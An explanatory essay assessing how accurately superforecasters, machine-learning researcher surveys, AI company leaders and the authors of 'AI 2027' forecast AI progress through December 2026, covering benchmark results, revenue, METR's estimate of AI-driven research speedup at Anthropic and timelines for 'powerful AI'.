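| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Experts: 60% chance | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

Only the question about work had reached its deadline by early December 2026. A forecast of a rising number can prove too low before its deadline, but nobody can tell that it was too high until the deadline, so the results so far are tilted toward underestimates. Todd, for instance, forecast $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 and thinks that figure may prove too high. Still, FrontierMath scores passed the experts' forecast for 2030 more than three years early, and later results cannot change that.

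The programming result is less precise because the hard section contained only 15 problems, as a reader of *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute's report on that wave, pointed out. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five of them. Before that, the four best models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to about two problems, so they underestimated the score by only about three problems.

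On the question about work, forecasters may have overestimated growth, though they underestimated the final level because their starting figure was outdated. The panel saw a figure of 2% for November 2024, but a later version of the study behind it implied about 4.1%. Forecasters who answered 4% therefore expected the share to double. If the final figure of 5.7% comes from the revised series, the share grew by about 40%.

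On the Millennium Prize, a set of seven famous mathematical problems, the experts' 60% looks good as a yes-or-no forecast, since its Brier score is 0.16 if the answer is yes. The timing was much more surprising, because OpenAI published its solution about a year after the survey, and 60% by the end of 2040 implies only about a 6% chance in the first year if the chance is the same every year. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving the event more than an 81% chance and another quarter less than 30%.

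The superforecasters no longer seem more cautious than the experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, the institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The superforecasters' median answer was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Since the summer of 2025, the superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

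Superforecasters were also asked when AI would overtake them. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, whose business depends on superforecasters, rejected the word "bullish" as a description of their answers. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, AI models had probably drawn level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. The results are more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead, so they don't settle when AI will pull ahead.

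### Surveys of machine learning researchers

The longest-running forecasts from AI researchers come from surveys that Katja Grace has led for the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the latest, the organizers emailed people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and used 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About one in ten replied.

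Each survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but the researchers must have seen much more progress than they had expected, because they moved the date 19 years earlier. If nothing else changes, the date should move later as time passes without the event. For example, with a constant chance each year, a forecast of 45 years in 2016 would still be 45 years in 2024, pointing to 2069.

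Some of the narrower forecasts have already failed. In 2022, the researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023, they said 2025, although AI could arguably do it already and certainly could by 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, Todd reports. Less than two years later, OpenAI published an AI solution to such a problem.

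The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the 2024 survey, the forecast date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. Some respondents may have imagined that people would keep certain jobs even if machines could do them better, but the gap suggests that many had not thought the questions through. A researcher who is an expert on one kind of algorithm hasn't necessarily thought carefully about the whole field.

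*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats a common criticism of such surveys, that they may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. If they do, the respondents still underestimated progress. The samples probably also include too few people from leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences Grace's team drew its list from. The surveys therefore mostly show what experts outside those companies think, not whether staff inside expected faster progress.

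### Why geopolitical skill did not carry over

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions such as whether a president will lose power by June. On most such questions nothing changes, so forecasters do well by starting from how rarely similar events happen and changing their estimate only on strong evidence. The same caution helped them on many of the Persuasion Tournament's questions, where dramatic events mostly did not happen. On the AI questions, it probably led them to the wrong starting point. No AI had ever won an Olympiad gold medal, but that was weak evidence that none would soon, because the systems' scores were rising every year.

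Earlier benchmarks were the better reference class, and their scores often rose quickly once they had left the bottom of the scale. A forecaster who extended the trend in benchmark scores would also have been taking the outside view, but from more relevant cases, so the outside view itself was not the mistake.

Even people who look at the trend can misread its shape. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 2% to 5.8% in six months. If it keeps rising by 3.8 points every six months, it will reach 21% after another two years. But the odds of solving a problem have tripled, from 1:49 to 3:49, and if they keep tripling every six months, the score will reach 83% in that time. Todd says he made a version of this mistake when he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when it was equivalent to one from 10% to 20%.

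Progress on FrontierMath was steep but fairly regular. The best score went from 2% before o3 to 40.7% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. The odds of a correct answer therefore rose 34-fold in about a year, then 23-fold in about nine months. The scores rose in jumps, and a forecaster in early 2025 could not have known that the pace would hold. Todd recalls that it was unclear then whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and his forecasts often fell between that trend and the earlier, slower one.

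Lack of technical knowledge probably made the problem worse. 80,000 Hours notes that the tournament's superforecasters knew less about AI than specialists, and that events had already disproved some of their forecasts about the computing power used to train models. Someone who doesn't follow the field may not know which methods are about to improve or how much companies plan to spend. But lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because even the experts gave the four AI results an average probability of only 24.6%. The superforecasters' later revisions suggest that paying more attention to AI can close much of the gap between the two groups.

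No experiment has separated these causes. Researchers could do so by giving some superforecasters a short course on AI, giving others only charts of past benchmark scores, and leaving a third group to work as usual. If the charts alone closed the gap, that would mean the main problem was the choice of base rate.

Simply believing the most aggressive forecast would not have been safe either. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

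### Do benchmarks overstate the change?

Skeptics reply that test scores are a poor measure of how much AI matters. Epoch AI partly agrees. RE-Bench, for example, consists of tidy research problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. The AI Digest's respondents predicted scores on such tests well but overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three. Most forecasters also expected little effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that no large effect has appeared.

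The reply doesn't excuse the forecasts, though, because the questions were about the scores. Someone who thinks benchmarks are meaningless can still predict that AI will do well on them. But forecasters seem to have linked benchmark scores to broader AI progress. On FrontierMath, the AI Digest's respondents who expected human-level AI later also tended to predict lower scores.

Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is harder to dismiss. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at an annual rate of $100 billion, several months before superforecasters expected them to reach $90 billion. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers benefit. The programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and people who believe that will keep paying for it.

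Progress in mathematics is better evidence that high scores can reflect abilities useful outside a test. FrontierMath's problems have known answers, and Todd had expected a larger gap between solving them and producing new mathematics. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. Yet mathematics is an unusually favorable case because other mathematicians or a computer can check a proof. A company that uses AI to choose a strategy may not know for years whether the advice was good.

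## Have AI company leaders forecast better than outsiders?

Most outsiders expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. AI company leaders predicted rapid progress and were closer to the truth about the general pace. But they got several dates wrong and rarely gave probabilities, and a small group of outsiders who published a detailed scenario seems to have done at least as well. Anthropic's boldest forecast, of "powerful AI" by early 2027, was still unresolved in December 2026.

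### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared the forecasting records of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI researchers had done better but still expected progress to be too slow. For the most part, only company leaders had been too optimistic, "and only a little". He suggested that when a leader predicts something within six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months.

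For his own formal forecasts, Todd checked whether the results fell within the ranges he had given. The table shows his central estimates.

| Question | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section (programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 6 hours | Over 3 hours by spring 2026 |
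| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, 2027 | 12% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

He counts the last three as within his ranges so far and the first two as misses, both much too slow.

Company leaders' forecasts are harder to score. They make most of them in interviews and essays, on subjects they choose, so they and the superforecasters haven't answered the same questions. How accurate the leaders appear therefore depends on which statements a reviewer picks. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the "loudest public predictions", had settled five forecasts by September 2026, four of them as misses. Three of the misses came from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

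Part of the conflict with Todd comes from scoring. The website marks a forecast as a miss if it hasn't come true by its deadline, while Todd asks how late it was. If a leader predicted an event within six months and it happened after nine, the website would record a miss and Todd a small error. A list of the loudest predictions also overrepresents the boldest ones. But critics dismissed some bold predictions that came true. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, forecast something like the later wave of AI results in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

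Todd's rule is also very loose for distant events. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast powerful AI within about two years. The rule multiplies six months by up to three, and doing the same with two years gives a range from early 2027 to early 2031, which would cover the views of Anthropic and many of its critics.

The period also favored anyone who habitually expects fast progress. Progress sped up during these 18 months, so such a person would have looked good, just as the "extremist" forecaster did when only the highest outcomes counted. Todd argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so he has some stake in the conclusion that the optimists were right, though he also reports that his own numbers were too low.

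### Ninety percent of the code

The best-known disputed forecast comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In March 2025 he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, quotes the full remark in a late 2025 essay on Anthropic's forecasts.

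If Amodei meant all the code that anyone writes, the first part of his prediction had proved false by September 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, an online review of such claims, grades that part "False in the relevant sense". Amodei's "I think" suggests a probability above 50%, but he gave no number.

When Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, asked about the forecast in October 2025, Amodei defended a narrower version, saying it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with, according to Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months*. His fuller remarks suggest that even at Anthropic the figure didn't hold for all code. Greenblatt thought AI probably wrote a majority of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to their shared projects, and a larger share of their single-use scripts. By that estimate, Amodei was only somewhat early. But his original forecast was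 about code in general, which is much harder for a chief executive to predict than how his own engineers will work.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much AI helps. Anthropic's staff reported around that time that its model Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster. If an engineer spends 30% of the week typing code and the rest on design, review and meetings, and AI takes over 90% of the typing without using any of the engineer's time, the week's work shrinks by 27%. The engineer is then about 1.37 times as fast. Amodei's forecast could therefore have been exactly right without AI speeding up AI research much.

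Amodei made a more important forecast at Davos in January 2026, when he said that "we might be 6 to 12 months away" from models doing "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's job from start to finish. The 12 months end in January 2027. By late 2026 AI could do large programming projects, but Anthropic's engineers were still directing the work, so "all" had not come true. Whether AI was doing "most" of the job depends on how one divides it up, and because Amodei said "might", no outcome could prove him wrong.

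### Altman, Hassabis and Musk

Other leaders have made similar forecasts. Many are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Stated confidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies" | "May" | Disputed; AI Forecast Ledger says missed |
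| Sam Altman, OpenAI | GPT-5 in summer 2025 | Not stated | Correct |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, January 2025 | AGI in three to five years | "Probably" | Open until 2028–2030 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Not stated | Missed |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI, late 2025 | Automated AI research by March 2028 | "May be quite wrong" about the date | Open |

Altman said that AI agents "may" materially change companies' output in 2025, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026). Programmers were certainly using agents by the end of that year. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $500 million a year by September, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. It is much less clear whether agents had materially changed companies' output, since METR's trial that spring found that AI tools slowed experienced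 programmers down. Strictly, Altman's forecast can't be graded as wrong, because he said only that the change "may" happen.

His GPT-5 date was correct, but OpenAI decides when to release its models. In the fall of 2024, Hassabis said AGI could arrive in as little as ten years, and by January 2025 he had cut that to three to five. It is too early to score either forecast, but the size of the change suggests he was quite uncertain.

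Musk has the worst record of the four company heads. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) says that he has predicted AGI within the next year for several years running. If AGI arrives, his latest forecast will look prescient, but only because he made one every year. In October 2025 he gave a 10% chance that xAI's next model, Grok 5, would be AGI. Company leaders rarely attach probabilities to their forecasts. Intelligibberish lists this one among the industry's boldest predictions, but if Grok 5 is not AGI, its Brier score will be only 0.01, where 0 is perfect.

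### Anthropic's date for "powerful AI"

Greenblatt knew of only one AI company, Anthropic, with an official forecast of when AGI would arrive. In March 2025, in a post about its recommendations to the White House, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, confirmed in September 2025 that this was still roughly the company's view.

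Anthropic's confidence varied across documents. In its recommendations, it wrote only that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It attributed the date to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In January 2025 he spoke of it arriving in two to three years. Greenblatt treated the forecast as implying a probability of about 50%.

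Amodei's essay defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. To make this easier to check, Greenblatt inferred that such a system could, without people, do virtually all AI research and virtually all the scientific research that can be done remotely at most companies. He also inferred that it could take over the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he argues, the forecast has failed.

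He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because of the trend in METR's measurements of the length of software task that AI can complete. The trend suggested that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks with 50% success and three-hour tasks with 80% success, which is far short of replacing a company's research staff. He also thought breakthroughs big enough to break the trend happened about once a decade.

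To make the disagreement testable before 2027, Greenblatt worked backward from Anthropic's date to what should happen along the way.

| Date | What Anthropic's forecast implied, according to Greenblatt |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks |
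| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row.

If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, a 50% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.25 and Greenblatt's 6% forecast a score of 0.004. That would still be weak evidence about who forecasts better, because he gave that outcome a 94% chance and Anthropic gave it about 50%, a ratio of less than two to one. If powerful AI does arrive in time, the evidence will favor Anthropic by more than eight to one.

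### How much of it has come true?

Anthropic's forecast has held up best in mathematics. Amodei's definition included proving unsolved theorems, and AI did so on a large scale within the forecast period. In October 2026, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, allotting an average of about three hours of computing to each, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #189*. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem. The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

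AI also did well on the part about writing difficult software from scratch. In 2026, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI could often complete massive programming projects if the results took little effort and few resources to check. He raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

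The definition also mentioned extremely good novels, and the evidence that AI can write them is poor. In late November, Mowshowitz, who follows new models closely and expects rapid progress, still called AI "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one reader's opinion, but it is consistent with AI having improved fastest at tasks where results are easy to check, since people can't check a novel the way they can check a proof.

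Automated AI research matters most for Greenblatt's test. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked inside the company for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined results from unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. Most of AI's contribution came from people using it as an assistant, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing only "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

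Greenblatt underestimated how much AI would speed up AI progress. He had expected a speedup of 15% to 30% in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but METR's figures imply about 70%. He had also reasoned that a 70% speedup would require engineers to become about ten times as fast. If he was right about that, Anthropic's engineers were already near the pace that his timeline required for late 2026; otherwise, AI speeds up research more easily than he thought.

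On the evidence up to December 2026, the forecast still looks more likely to fail than to come true by July 2027, because AI wasn't doing virtually all of any company's research. But 6% now seems too low. Even if Greenblatt is right about July 2027, his estimate of when powerful AI will arrive could be further off than Anthropic's. In late 2025 he thought it was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten, which suggests a central date in the early 2030s. If powerful AI arrives in mid-2028, Anthropic's forecast will have been about a year too early and Greenblatt's several years too late.

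### The outsiders behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted even faster progress than most company leaders did and was far more specific. One of its main authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, but he and his colleagues wrote it as outsiders.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each measure, they divided the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace, so 1 means on schedule. The combined figure was 0.65, at which progress expected to take nine months would have taken about 14. A preliminary update in July gave a figure of 0.75, at which the same progress would have taken 12 months.

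The average conceals large differences between individual predictions. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted $18 billion a year for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. It also predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion.

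Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and the result depended on how they averaged. They averaged within categories and then across them. A plain average of all the individual predictions is 0.75 and the median is 0.84, but they consider those figures less informative. They also describe most of their qualitative predictions as on pace, which is a more subjective judgment.

Still, *AI 2027* compares well with company leaders' forecasts. Under Todd's rule, progress runs at between a third and all of the pace that leaders predict, while he puts it at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The scenario was also meant to show the single most likely course of events, which its authors expected to come earlier than their median date, so some delay was likely even by their own forecasts.

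Their later forecasts were less successful. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2029. In April he moved it to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). After METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times, five months ahead of the original scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group.

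Outside forecasters including Lifland now think that AI will probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027. Lifland's previous median was about 2030, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz puts the chance of this happening in 2027 somewhat below 50% and complains that the forecasters should have revised their estimates sooner, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. If he is right, these outsiders understood the technology well but gave too little weight to what insiders were telling them.

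### What leaders know and what they stand to gain

Company leaders can see models that the public can't. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had publicly reported a speedup of 1.7 times, but METR arrived at 1.9 on the company's index of benchmark scores after adding these newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

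Leaders can also steer their companies toward what they have predicted. Pachocki described OpenAI's date of March 2028 as a goal the company plans around, so its efforts should make the forecast more likely to come true. But a company can't schedule a scientific discovery the way it schedules a product launch, so steering helps less with forecasts of AGI than with forecasts such as Altman's date for GPT-5.

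AI companies, however, need enormous sums of money, and investors will pay more for a company that seems close to automating office work. METR conducted its review while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Amodei was then also calling on the whole industry to slow down. That doesn't look like a simple sales pitch, though a company can also attract investors by warning that its product is becoming dangerously capable.

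AI companies sometimes have an incentive to understate their progress. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speedup of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version that METR read was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible, though the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which gave the company a reason to prefer the lower figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the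 early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason for the lower figure is that earlier scores understated how good Anthropic's models were, which would make the later improvement look too steep.

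### Slower progress on real work

Other company data suggest that leaders and outsiders who predict rapid progress may both be overestimating it. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark-based forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own researchers' use of AI. AI succeeded 80% of the time only on short tasks, which take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam had adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

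Estimates based on benchmarks were roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and roughly six hours, 41 times Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would still leave the estimates three or four times as long as the companies' figures.

Such a gap might not delay progress for long. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, a 33-fold gap closes in about 20 months and a threefold gap in about six. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. He says OpenAI's actual figure rose much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

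A few months of data from one company can't settle that. Researchers may give a better model harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold down its success rate even as it improves. An 80% standard is also strict for messy work. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on easily checked programming projects that would take a person years. He and Naam could both be right, because they describe different kinds of work. But Anthropic's definition of powerful AI covers both kinds, and by Naam's figures AI was far behind Greenblatt's timeline, in which it would usually complete two-week tasks inside AI companies by June.

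Naam also doubts that AI explains most of Anthropic's acceleration. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that doesn't rule out other inputs. According to Infobae, METR also accepts that its index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

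His argument depends on figures that only the companies could have collected, and he criticizes Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI. The data don't show that company leaders were lying. A leader who sees new models solve famous math problems may sincerely expect them to do office work soon, even while the company's own staff are correcting the same models' mistakes.

### Do ordinary employees agree with their leaders?

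Employees see the same models but don't speak for the company, so their views are a useful check on their leaders' forecasts. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic apart from Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI as early as 2027, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. A reader commenting on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, the forum version of his essay, suggested that the date had become a "slightly stale 'company line'" that nobody had officially withdrawn. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, staff from AI companies gave much the same forecasts as computer scientists and economists, which also suggests that the earliest dates come from company leaders rather than their staff.

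Employees are very optimistic when they describe their own work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff put the average speedup from AI at four times in an internal survey in April 2026, while Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7. Greenblatt wrote in the title of an essay on the claim, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that he would radically shorten his timelines if it were true. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive.

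METR calls those October answers very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little effort in informal polls, and a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual staff do. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial had also misjudged how AI affected their speed.

In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz reports a poll in which 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. Presumably fewer expected powerful AI by then, since outperforming Nobel Prize winners in most fields is a much higher bar than making one such discovery. Mowshowitz thought nearly all of the staff should have said yes to the poll's question. Weeks later, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which some people might count as a discovery of that rank, although there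 is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.
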